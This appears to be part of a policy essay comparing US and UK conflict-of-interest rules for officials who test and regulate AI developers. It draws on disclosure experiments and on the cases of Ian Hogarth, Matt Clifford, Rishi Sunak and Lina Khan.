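The study does not prove that the money changed anyone's vote. Companies may hire experts who already like their products and would have voted the same way without being paid. The FDA had excluded some people with serious conflicts, so the results may understate what would happen if everyone could vote.

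An earlier study was more reassuring about the final decisions. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, examined 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. Excluding members with conflicts would often have reduced support for a drug but would not have changed the majority's verdict at any meeting. The two studies are compatible because a large committee can easily outvote a biased member.

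A CAISI test has no such protection if two or three people design it and write the report. The FDA evidence therefore supports keeping an evaluator away from a company that still pays her. It is less relevant to an evaluator who has left the company and sold her shares, because Pham-Kanter studied financial ties, not past employment. It also suggests that an adviser who consults for several developers may pose less risk than one who consults for a single company, although US law would require the adviser with several clients to recuse herself from more work.

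### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a tie is easier than removing it, but disclosure can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars that they could see only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other students who had examined the jars closely. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in some of those cases the estimator knew how the adviser was paid.

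| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| From high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about their incentive. Estimators who knew took about $6 off the advice instead of $3, but this did not make up for the extra $4 the advisers had added. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so once they had given fair warning, and because they wanted to offset the discount they expected.

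Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure helped when advice recipients could punish a biased adviser. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias in settings such as medicine, where advisers expect to put the recipient first.

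*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports the most useful result for government. Unlike the 2005 experiment, it let advisers turn down the biased incentive. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, so that they had nothing to disclose.

Unlike the students, an official has a career to protect and can face discipline. Her form also goes to an ethics official who can take her off the work, while the students who received advice could only decide how far to trust it. Filing a form is therefore less likely to make her more biased. The risk is greater if she tells her director that she used to work at Anthropic, gets permission to test its model anyway and feels that disclosing this has settled the matter.

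Sah and Loewenstein's result supports public over confidential disclosure, at least for people who run tests or write rules. Someone who knows that reporters will see her shares in a developer has a reason to sell them before she starts. Disclosure cannot work this way for a former job, which she cannot sell. If her old company's model needs testing, handing the work to a colleague is safer than having her disclose the job and carry on.

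## How the UK manages conflicts

A former Anthropic researcher who joins AISI tells her line manager about her old job, and the manager decides which work to keep her away from. At CAISI, she would check that job against a legal list of covered relationships. The UK has no criminal ban like section 208 and no fixed limit on how much stock an official may own, so officials and their departments negotiate much of what its codes of conduct mean in each case.

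### Who follows which code

Civil servants, including AISI's staff, follow the Civil Service Code, which has a basis in statute, and the more detailed Civil Service Management Code. Special advisers, who are ministers' political aides, count as temporary civil servants, but they need not be politically impartial and have their own code. Ministers follow the Ministerial Code. Outsiders who chair or sit on the boards of public bodies follow the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, and their letters of appointment can add terms. All these codes draw on the Seven Principles of Public Life, which require office holders to avoid divided loyalties, according to the Cabinet Office's *Letter from the Cabinet Secretary* (2021).

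The Civil Service Management Code (UK Civil Service, 2016) lets staff invest freely unless their work calls for limits. They may not take part in any decision that could affect the value of their investments. They must declare any shares, held by themselves or by a spouse, partner or child, whose value they could raise through their job, and must sell them if their department tells them to.

The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* gives managers more detailed instructions. Officials declare their interests before they receive a job offer and again whenever those interests change. Their line manager then decides whether the interests create an actual, potential or perceived conflict. Officials must remove an actual conflict, for example by recusing themselves, selling shares or giving up an outside role. A potential or perceived conflict may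 continue if the department manages it, perhaps by monitoring the official more closely.

The manager's choice of label therefore matters, but the definitions do not make it easy. An actual conflict exists if an outside interest "could" impair an official's judgment now, and a potential conflict exists if it could do so in the future. A manager who wants to keep a specialist on a project has some room to call her conflict potential. To help prevent this, the guidance recommends that managers consider how they would explain the decision to a judge or defend it in public, and that a second colleague check it. The permanent secretary is ultimately accountable.

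Ministers have more say over their own conflicts. They declare their interests and receive advice from their permanent secretary and the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards. But each minister is personally responsible for deciding what to do, according to the Ministerial Code as quoted in the Independent Adviser's *List of Ministers' Interests* (2026). A minister who kept shares in a frontier developer while setting AI policy would risk losing her job, whereas a US cabinet secretary who did the same could go to prison.

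The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) requires outside appointees to declare relevant interests publicly, including those of close family, and to stay out of matters in which they have a financial interest. Appointees who break the code are in breach of their terms of appointment.

### Negotiated terms and the US ban

The two systems differ most for someone who owns shares:

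| | US section 208 | UK civil service rules |
|---|---|---|
| Work affected | Particular matters with a direct and predictable effect on the holding | Any decision that could affect the holding's value |
| Small holdings | Exempt up to fixed limits if listed | No fixed limits |
| Relatives | Spouse and minor children | Also partners, adult children, parents and siblings, as well as close friends |
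| Who can let the official take part | The appointing official, by a written waiver | Usually the line manager, by an agreed mitigation |
| Penalty | Up to five years in prison | Discipline |

As written, the UK rule covers more. If officials had to avoid every decision that could affect their investments, a Treasury official with an ordinary share portfolio could hardly work on tax. Managers have to interpret the rule sensibly, so how strict it is in practice depends on them.

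Suppose the evaluator with $4 million of stock in her old company joined AISI. Her department could tell her to sell, as an American agency could. If it let her keep the stock and she tested the company's model, she would not be committing a crime, though she might lose her job. If the company's shares were publicly listed and she traded on what she learned from the test, she could be prosecuted for insider dealing.

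The UK rules also treat former jobs differently, with no equivalent of the American one-year limit. The nonprofit veteran who leads a team at AISI has to declare relevant past employers and close working relationships, especially in her early years as a civil servant. If she had to choose between bids for a research contract and one came from a nonprofit she left three years ago, her manager could still take her off the decision. A different manager might see no problem, and she could not point to a rule that settles it.

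A clear advantage of negotiation is that a department can ask for terms no statute provides for. The UK's deal with the first chair of AISI is the best example.

### Ian Hogarth's shares

In June 2023, the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became AISI. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four of his investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. The taskforce was likely to test Anthropic's models.

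Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department had decided the company was outside the taskforce's scope. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. The department has not explained how that arrangement works. He might have promised any proceeds to charity, which would not be enough under US law.

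He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information from the job.

The most unusual term was that Hogarth sold the shares at their value when he became chair, regardless of what they were worth at the time of the sale.

### What a frozen price removes

Suppose a new chair owns shares worth £1 million on the day he starts and sells them nine months later. The table shows what he receives under three kinds of deal. The last is a cap, which the government later used for Matt Clifford's shares in Faculty.

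| Value on the day of sale | Ordinary sale | Price fixed at the start | Price capped at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 million | £4 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| £600,000 | £600,000 | £1 million, if anyone will pay it | £600,000 |

If Hogarth's shares rise to £4 million, selling them at a fixed price of £1 million costs him £3 million. An American official could keep that £3 million and, with a certificate of divestiture, defer the tax on it. Hogarth's deal removes any financial reason to help the company while he still owns the shares, or to delay the sale because he has heard that its next model is good.

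The £3 million instead goes to whoever buys the shares for £1 million. This is no problem for the government if the buyer is a stranger, but the chair could do a friend or business partner a very large favour by helping the company before selling him the shares. The register does not name the buyers of Hogarth's shares, and anyone copying this deal should require the seller to name the buyers.

A fixed price should also protect the chair if the shares fall, but only if someone has already agreed to buy them at that price. Nobody else would pay £1 million for shares worth £600,000. Without a committed buyer, the fixed price prevents the chair from gaining if the shares rise, but he can still lose if they fall, so he still has some reason to protect the company until he sells.

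The frozen price cost Hogarth only the growth between June 2023 and the sale. By selling, he also gave up any later growth, which in Anthropic's case was probably the larger loss, given the company's value by 2026. Few candidates with most of their wealth in one developer would accept both losses as readily as an investor with many other holdings.

### His continued work at Plural

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope. He also agreed to step back from any direct economic interest in those companies, except where he was only a small passive investor in a fund. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's wording leaves it unclear whether he gave up his share of Plural's profits from such companies or only his say in decisions about them.

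David Sacks was in a similar position at Craft Ventures. His waivers dealt with what he could do as an official, while Hogarth's terms also limited what he could do at his firm. The extra limit is useful because an AISI chair who knew which developers were struggling with safety tests could help his partners choose investments, even if he made no improper decisions at AISI.

But those terms depended on Hogarth staying silent, and his partners at Plural knew where he worked. If he suddenly lost interest in a company he had once praised, they could guess why. The government's specific recusal covered only procurement, so Hogarth had to rely on the general code for appointees to decide when to recuse himself from research or testing that affected a company in Plural's portfolio.

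### Matt Clifford's terms as adviser

Matt Clifford had even more outside interests. He co-founded and ran Entrepreneur First, a venture capital firm, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money. He led the review that produced the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and in January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities.

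*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists 40 direct investments (including Faculty), four investments held through a partnership, and six private funds. Some have little to do with AI, but others are clearly related to it, such as Honu AI and the San Francisco Compute Company.

His terms did not require him to sell most of these. They placed special limits on companies whose main or significant business was AI applications, training AI models, safety tools, UK digital skills, or computing infrastructure. During his appointment:

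- He could not make new investments in such companies.
- He had to stay out of decisions about buying or selling stakes in them.
- He could not change the size of his holdings without the permanent secretary's written agreement.
- He had to stay out of all public procurement decisions.
- He could not change his stake in certain funds if his share of any one company in the fund was worth more than about £2,500.

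If the permanent secretary let Clifford sell an asset, they could also decide whether he kept any gain made since the day before his appointment. This control is weaker than Hogarth's frozen price, because the permanent secretary could let Clifford keep the gain, but it is still more than an American ethics official can normally impose.

The £2,500 threshold applied to funds in which Clifford was a small passive investor. If he had £50,000 in a fund that put 10% of its money into one start-up, his share of that start-up would be £5,000, so he could neither add to his stake in the fund nor reduce it. If the fund put no more than 5% into any company, he could do either. The threshold never required him to sell, whereas an American official who exceeds the limit for sector funds has to give up the work or some of the investment.

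The only holding Clifford had to try to sell was his stake in Faculty, for no more than it was worth when he signed the terms. If the stake had not been valued in the previous 12 months, he and the company would work out the price themselves and discuss it with the department. This is a weak safeguard because the seller and the company may both prefer a high price. The register shows that he has since sold the whole stake.

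Under further terms covering Entrepreneur First, Clifford had to stay out of all investment decisions, give the firm no investment advice and not advise the AI-related companies it backed. The firm could not invest in any AI-related company that he had advised since his appointment. These terms lasted until ten weeks after he left the post, unless the permanent secretary released him earlier, satisfied that he knew nothing commercially valuable about government policy in that field. Ten weeks is short for someone who may know about a computing project that the government plans to announce in six months. The terms partly addressed this by requiring him to discuss any inside information with the permanent secretary when he left.

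Clifford also declared that a family member was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a safety nonprofit. The relative's recent loan to the same department had ended. No condition in the published terms deals specifically with this tie. Under the US impartiality rule, having a spouse, parent or child at the centre might have kept him out of matters such as a contract with the centre, but not out of advising on AI policy.

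### What the public could see

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not publish Clifford's declaration when he began the review that led to the action plan. It published the declaration on 10 October 2024, after a Freedom of Information request on 12 September and five weeks after his term as lead reviewer had ended. In its *Response* (2024), the department withheld the value of his shareholdings as personal data and said it kept no total of the conflicts it had identified for the review.

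Clifford had to stay out of matters in which he had a financial interest, but his job was to advise on the whole AI industry. Without the values of his holdings or a list of his recusals, nobody outside the department can tell how often he had to step aside. The US public disclosure form gives a value range for each holding, but part-time White House advisers usually file a confidential form instead. Clifford's register therefore told the public more than most of his American counterparts' forms would have.

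Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) gives the public much less information about Ashman, its managing partner, and covers her appointment at greater length than her interests. The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund came out of Clifford's action plan, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. Ashman was chosen from more than 60 candidates in a five-stage process, and ministers had no part in it because hers is a civil service post. Under mitigations agreed with the permanent secretary, she stays out of decisions that create real or perceived conflicts with her interests. The notice does not name any companies, list any shares or describe the mitigations.

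One likely reason for the difference is that Clifford was an outside appointee and Ashman is a civil servant. The code for appointees requires them to declare relevant interests publicly. For senior civil servants who do not sit on a department's board, the government requires publication only of paid outside work. That rule is defensible for an official who manages a benefits office, but much harder to defend for someone who runs a fund that invests public money in companies. A founder whom the fund turned down could not find out whether Ashman owned shares in a competitor or whether she had taken part in the decision.

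### From ARIA to Anthropic

Clifford left his post as the prime minister's adviser in 2025 after about six months, for personal reasons, according to The Guardian's *Keir Starmer’s AI tsar to step down after six months in role* (2025). He stayed on as chair of ARIA.

On 31 July 2026, officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They assessed whether he could do so and remain chair of ARIA, and in August they agreed mitigations with the interim permanent secretary. The science minister later described these in a letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would prevent the company from gaining an advantage from information he received at ARIA.

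On 2 September, the public learned that Clifford would be Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America. These include the British government, which had appointed him to chair ARIA.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the combination of posts "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal.

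Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Both could be true, since a chair can see that his position is becoming impossible without being asked to resign.

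On the day of the announcement, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, sent the business secretary six questions in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked what criteria the department had used, whether it had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, and whether it would publish its assessment.

At the government's request, Clifford agreed to stay as interim chair until 6 November. The terms for those two months were stricter:

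| | August terms | Interim terms |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions he must avoid | Those that could benefit Anthropic | Also those that could shape the wider AI sector in a way that gives Anthropic a disproportionate benefit |
| New ARIA partnerships with Anthropic | No published ban | Banned |
| Use of his ARIA position | No published limit | He may not use it to promote Anthropic or its fundraising |
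| Reporting | The department keeps the terms under review | ARIA reports to the department every fortnight |

McDonald expressed confidence in the new terms but ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts. In his letter, he summarised the August measures but left out the assessment behind them. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal. He implied that some exist, though, because officials had considered whether mitigations would be enough for Clifford to stay.

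### Whether recusal could have worked

The government's case rests on how ARIA works. Its executive team, not its chair, decides what to buy and which projects within a programme get money, as Anthropic pointed out in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026). ARIA has a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers. According to *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (The Next Web, 2026), Anthropic said that Clifford could not see or take part in talks between the two organisations, which ARIA's executives handled with outside lawyers. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper. Recusal was a reasonable answer if the only problem was that he might favour Anthropic in its dealings with ARIA.

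openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026), an opinion piece strongly hostile to the move, argued that an ARIA chair sees confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had recently bought several start-ups, including the biotech company Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. Keeping Clifford out of ARIA's talks with Anthropic would not address what he learned from ARIA's dealings with others.

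Suppose ARIA's board hears that a small company it funds has found a much cheaper way to train AI models but will run out of money by Christmas. Nobody mentions Anthropic, so Clifford has no obvious reason to leave the room. He now knows that the company is valuable and would probably accept a low offer. He has promised not to use this information to help Anthropic and may keep that promise, but he cannot forget what he heard, and nobody at ARIA could tell whether it affected a conversation at Anthropic six months later.

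He could have avoided the problem by leaving every discussion of AI, but he would have missed many discussions because, as Onwurah noted, much of ARIA's research concerns or uses AI. Anthropic's purchase of a biotech company suggests that even a discussion of biology might pose a conflict. A chair also has to judge the chief executive and set the agency's direction, which is difficult without seeing the whole portfolio.

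I find the critics' case more convincing when applied to a permanent arrangement. The interim terms support it, because they covered the wider AI sector as well as Anthropic's own dealings. They also restricted ARIA itself, which for two months could not agree a partnership with Anthropic even if Anthropic made the best offer. That was tolerable until November, but it would have been strange to restrict a research agency in this way for years to suit its part-time chair.

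The code for appointees also supports the critics' position. It instructs appointees to ensure that no conflict "could reasonably be perceived to arise", and two committee chairs reasonably perceived one within a week. The department seems to have followed the less strict approach of the civil service guidance, which allows a perceived conflict to continue if someone manages it.

US law would not necessarily have stopped Clifford from holding both posts. If ARIA had been an American agency and he had served part-time, section 208 would have kept him out of matters that directly and predictably affected Anthropic's finances, but he could still have chaired the agency and heard about everything else. The main difference is that he could have gone to prison for a single deliberate violation, which might have made him or his lawyers less willing for him to hold both posts.

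The code's rule on new jobs is weak. An appointee who wants another job during her term must tell the chair or the department in advance and let them comment, but the code does not require their agreement. Clifford's terms as the prime minister's adviser were stricter and barred him from taking any new job without the permanent secretary's agreement. If the same clause had applied at ARIA, the department would have had to approve or refuse the Anthropic job rather than just decide how to manage the result.

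### Leaving government for a developer

The UK's business appointment rules cover people who leave government altogether. *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, published by the government, gives three reasons for the rules: officials might favour a company they hope to join, they might exploit their contacts and inside knowledge after leaving, and their new employer might gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

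| Who | How long the rules last | Which jobs need an application | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | All | The prime minister, advised by the Civil Service Commission |
| Other senior civil servants | Two years | Those that overlap with their old work | Their department |
| More junior civil servants | Usually one year | Those that overlap with their old work | Their department |
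| Special advisers | One or two years, depending on seniority | All except jobs with their party | The permanent secretary |

Permanent secretaries normally wait at least three months before starting a new job and, like directors general, generally cannot lobby the government for two years. For everyone else, the department chooses the conditions, which can include a waiting period, a lobbying ban or a ban on certain work for the new employer. No condition can last more than two years from the official's last day on the payroll.

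Suppose a junior AISI evaluator who has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic wants to join OpenAI. She has to apply for permission because she has dealt with OpenAI in her job and has seen a competitor's confidential information. The department could make her wait six months and then bar her from any OpenAI project where her knowledge of Anthropic's models would be useful. It might pay her during the wait.

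Section 207 would not limit what a former CAISI evaluator did inside OpenAI. The British rules are therefore better suited to the main risk in this field, which is that an evaluator takes one developer's secrets to another. But they are far easier to ignore, because they list no penalty for a former civil servant who takes a job without permission, while breaking section 207 is a crime.

### The end of the advisory committee

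Until 13 October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials on new jobs. Few people defended it, and Eric Pickles, who had chaired it, told MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless, utterly pointless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The government complained that some people waited months for an answer and that the delay put people off public service.

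The government split the work of the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments between two existing offices. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now advises former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior officials and special advisers. Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament that the prime minister can now ask former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance pay, and that the Commission will regularly audit departments' decisions about less senior staff.

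Severance pay is small compared with a salary at a frontier developer, so the threat of having to repay it is unlikely to deter anyone such a company wants to hire. The audits are more promising. Departments handle the vast majority of applications, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025), presumably including nearly all those from people who test AI models. An audit could reveal whether one department makes these evaluators wait six months while another approves their applications with no waiting period.

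Ministers also asked the Commission to accept some late applications. ACOBA normally refused to consider them, so someone who broke the rules by starting a job early could face no conditions at all. ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, still thought the new structure was not enough. In *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025), she called for simpler, stronger rules and more commitment from departments. A new Ethics and Integrity Commission, launched the day ACOBA closed, will not fill the gap, because it cannot investigate anyone or take complaints.

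### Sunak's conditions and Clifford's

One of ACOBA's last cases involved Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister until July 2024, wanted to become a paid senior adviser to the company and give his earnings to charity. ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025) found that he had never met Anthropic one-to-one in office and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. ACOBA still imposed conditions. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the government for Anthropic, advise it on government contracts or start any contact with the government on its behalf. He could give only general advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and could never use confidential information from his time in office.

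The two-year conditions ended in July 2026, about two months before Clifford joined the same company. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI more recently than Sunak had held office, and his main job at Anthropic was to be dealing with governments. Yet the business appointment rules do not seem to have applied to Clifford, because he was an outside appointee, not a minister or civil servant. His published terms as adviser contained no lobbying ban, and the ten-week limits had expired in 2025.

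According to The Next Web, Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy made the practical objection that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the government's position when it later wants to be cautious. ACOBA had the same worry about Sunak, and thought no condition could remove the appearance of lobbying if he contacted the government for Anthropic at all. For outside appointees such as Clifford, the Cabinet Office lets each public body set its own rules on jobs after office, so the limits on what he could do for Anthropic after leaving ARIA depended largely on ARIA's rules.

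## What the law says about officials' beliefs

The Commerce Department lawyer who signed an open letter calling for a halt to superhuman AI owns no AI shares and has never worked in the field. Most conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to him because they cover money, jobs and family ties. The US impartiality rule does address his position. Under Note 2, agencies should not read the rule as suggesting that officials should stay out of a matter "because of their political, religious, or moral views".

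The note protects the lawyer and, equally, a colleague who thinks any AI regulation hands the future to China. It less clearly covers predictions such as "superhuman AI would probably kill everyone," which is a factual claim rather than a political or moral view like "governments should halt superhuman AI." The difference hardly matters in practice, because nothing else in the rule makes a factual opinion a tie.

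Note 2 governs only how to read the impartiality rule. A supervisor may still give the lawyer's work to someone else, and a court may still throw out a decision by an official who refused to consider the evidence. The note also protects officials' beliefs, but not everything they do for a cause.

### Membership, donations and board seats

An official has a covered relationship with any organisation in which she is an "active participant". The Office of Government Ethics gives enough detail to sort the common kinds of involvement:

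| What the official does for a safety nonprofit | Covered relationship? |
|---|---|
| Pays dues | No |
| Gives money, or asks friends to give | Not by itself |
| Spends a lot of time promoting one of its programmes | Probably |
| Coordinates its fundraising | Probably |
| Acts as its spokesperson or chairs a committee | Yes |
| Sits on its board | Yes, and section 208 treats its finances as hers |

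In OGE's example, a tax official belongs to a private group restoring a railway station and chairs its annual fundraising drive. The official should not help decide whether the group qualifies for tax exemption, but could if they were an ordinary member who sent the group a cheque every year.

Like a former job, an active role in an outside organization restricts an official only in matters that involve specific parties. Suppose a CAISI official chairs a safety nonprofit's fundraising committee. She needs permission to help decide whether CAISI gives the nonprofit a contract, but not to help write a testing rule that the nonprofit has spent years demanding, because a general rule has no specific parties.

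Active participation in an organization creates a covered relationship only while the participation continues. If she resigns from the nonprofit's fundraising committee the day before she joins CAISI, she has no covered relationship with the nonprofit. If she resigns from its board instead, the covered relationship lasts another year, because the rule treats past service as a director like a past job.

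The rule covers only organisations. Effective altruism is a movement, with no board and no ability to bid for a contract, so even a lifelong commitment to it does not by itself give an official a covered relationship. An official who helps run an effective altruist charity does have a covered relationship with that charity. Signing an open letter does not make the lawyer an active participant in the group that published it, though spending months collecting other people's signatures might.

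### Ties that are not on the list

The process for unlisted ties, such as a lifelong friendship, comes from paragraph (a)(3) of the rule. Nothing limits this catch-all to personal relationships.

Note 2 rules out using the catch-all against a belief alone, but an official may also have said or done something because of that belief. If the lawyer had spent two years publicly urging the government to shut down OpenAI, a reasonable person might doubt that he could judge a complaint against OpenAI fairly. The doubt would come from his statements about one company, not from his general opinion of AI.

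The catch-all is also weak, because the rule requires recusal only when doubt about an official's impartiality comes from a covered relationship or from the finances of someone in her household. In other cases, ethics staff can advise her to step aside, but she can ignore that advice without breaking the rule.

### Prejudging a company and prejudging a policy

Companies cannot sue to enforce the ethics rules, but they can ask a court to overturn a decision on the grounds that an official had already made up her mind. The constitutional right to due process requires officials to keep an open mind. Courts are much stricter about this when the official is judging one company than when she is writing rules for a whole industry.

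The stricter test comes from *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a 1970 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising and unfair competition, had accused a charm school of falsely advertising that its courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint, and the agency's lawyers appealed to the commissioners.

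While the FTC was considering an appeal in a case against a charm school, its chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech to newspaper publishers in which he asked about the standards of papers that carried ads for "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". Six months later he took part in the decision against the school, which a court overturned. Under the court's test, an official must not judge a case if a disinterested observer could conclude that he has "in some measure adjudged the facts as well as the law" before hearing it.

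Officials who write rules have far more freedom under the D.C. Circuit's *Association of National Advertisers v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). In 1978 the FTC proposed restrictions on television advertising aimed at children. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already said in a speech that advertisers exploit children's credulity and that sugary foods may harm them. Advertisers asked the courts to remove him from the rulemaking. A trial judge applied the Cinderella test and agreed, but the D.C. Circuit reversed.

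It held that a court can remove a rule-writer only on clear and convincing evidence that he has "an unalterably closed mind" about questions on which the rule depends. The court gave three main reasons:

- An agency that writes rules is using power borrowed from Congress, and nobody expects members of Congress to have no opinions about a bill.
- A rule depends on general facts, such as whether children understand advertising, which are hard to separate from policy. A case depends on who did what.
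- The agency has to form a tentative view before it can propose a rule at all.

Judge Harold Leventhal, who agreed with the result, added that it would be absurd for an agency to put an industry through a rulemaking without first suspecting that something was wrong.

A rule for frontier developers would probably get the more lenient test even though it would apply to only five or six companies. The D.C. Circuit relied on a Supreme Court decision that treated an order on railway charges as rulemaking because it applied to all the railways, even though it might harm one of them.

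Suppose the FTC considers a rule on how developers describe their safety tests, and separately accuses one developer of lying about its tests. The table shows how a commissioner's earlier public statements would probably affect her role in each.

| What she said before joining the FTC | Writing the rule | Judging the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should halt superhuman AI | May take part | May take part |
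| Developers exaggerate how safe their models are | May take part | Probably may take part |
| This developer lied about these tests | Probably may take part | Must stay out |
| Nothing could persuade me that the rule is unnecessary | Must stay out if she meant it | May take part |

The lawyer's open letter therefore does not disqualify him from either task. It would be very hard to prove that a rule-writer has an unalterably closed mind, because few officials would admit it, and any statement that they will consider the evidence counts in their favour. Pertschuk, for example, ended his speech by calling for open-minded analysis.

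Most of CAISI's work is neither rulemaking nor a legal judgment. A test report does not determine anyone's rights, so a developer that thinks the evaluator prejudged its model would probably have no decision to challenge.

### Lina Khan and Meta

Lina Khan became the FTC's chair in June 2021 with a long record of criticising big technology companies. She had been legal director of the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, and had helped lead a House investigation into Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Facebook (now Meta) tried to have her removed from two cases.

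In August 2021, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, voted to refile a lawsuit that accused Facebook (now Meta) of monopolising social networking. The company argued that her vote made the lawsuit invalid because she had prejudged the case. Judge James Boasberg disagreed in January 2022, because voting to sue made her more like a prosecutor than a judge, and prosecutors do not have to be as neutral. A prosecutor's opinions are also less dangerous because someone else decides the case. Boasberg decided this one, ruling for Meta in November 2025.

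The second case was harder for Khan. In 2022 the FTC tried to stop Meta from buying Within, which made virtual reality fitness apps. The agency brought part of the case before its own commissioners, so Khan might have had to act as a judge. Meta asked her to step aside. She refused, and on 31 January 2023 two of the other three commissioners supported her decision.

The FTC's *Order Denying Petition for Recusal* relied mainly on the difference between opinions about policy and opinions about a case. Khan's writings concerned social networking, and she had never commented on the purchase of Within, a deal that did not exist when she made the statements. The order added that lawyers for an advocacy group do not necessarily share all its positions, and that the president had chosen Khan partly for her expertise. Disqualifying people for strong views would make their experience count against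 them.

The third commissioner, Republican Christine Wilson, argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* that Khan had done much more than express a philosophy. In 2017 Khan signed a letter urging the FTC to block Facebook's acquisitions. In a 2018 interview, she said that if Facebook announced another acquisition, she hoped the FTC would "look at that very closely and block it". In 2020 she wrote that Facebook was repeating its old strategy in virtual reality and that regulators should prevent this.

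Wilson also compared Khan with Dixon, the chairman in the charm school case. Another court had faulted Dixon for judging drug companies he had earlier investigated for a Senate committee. The House report Khan worked on discussed Meta's purchases of virtual reality companies, including some that later appeared in the FTC's complaint. The majority replied that Dixon had investigated the same conduct he later judged, while the House report mentioned virtual reality only a few times in 450 pages.

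The majority was more convincing about the House report than about the interview. A call to block whatever Facebook buys next applies to every later purchase, even if the speaker has never heard of the target. The majority noted that Meta had completed other purchases unchallenged during Khan's tenure, but Wilson replied that Khan had never voted on any of them.

The FTC's top ethics official, Lorielle Pankey, had sided with Wilson and recommended that Khan step aside to avoid an appearance of bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023). Pankey left the choice to Khan and concluded that taking part would not be an ethics violation. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Pankey wrote of having "strong reservations" about Khan judging the case because of Khan's recent comments about Facebook.

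The House Judiciary Committee's *Jordan Advances Oversight of FTC with Ethics Inquiry and Transcribed Interviews* quoted the impartiality rule's instruction that officials not take part when a reasonable person would question their impartiality. But that instruction applies to household finances and covered relationships, and Meta had not claimed that Khan had either. Pankey's advice relied on the rule's catch-all provision, so Khan was free to reject it. The public learned the full scope of the advice only in June 2023, because the FTC had blacked out parts of Wilson's dissent.

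The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Asks FTC IG To Investigate Ethics Officer* (2023) said that public records showed Pankey herself owned at least $15,001 of Meta stock, above the $15,000 limit for specific-party matters. Whether advising Khan counted as substantial work on the Meta case is debatable. But the law treats working on the case while owning those shares as a potential crime, and it leaves Khan to judge whether her public campaign against Meta should disqualify her.

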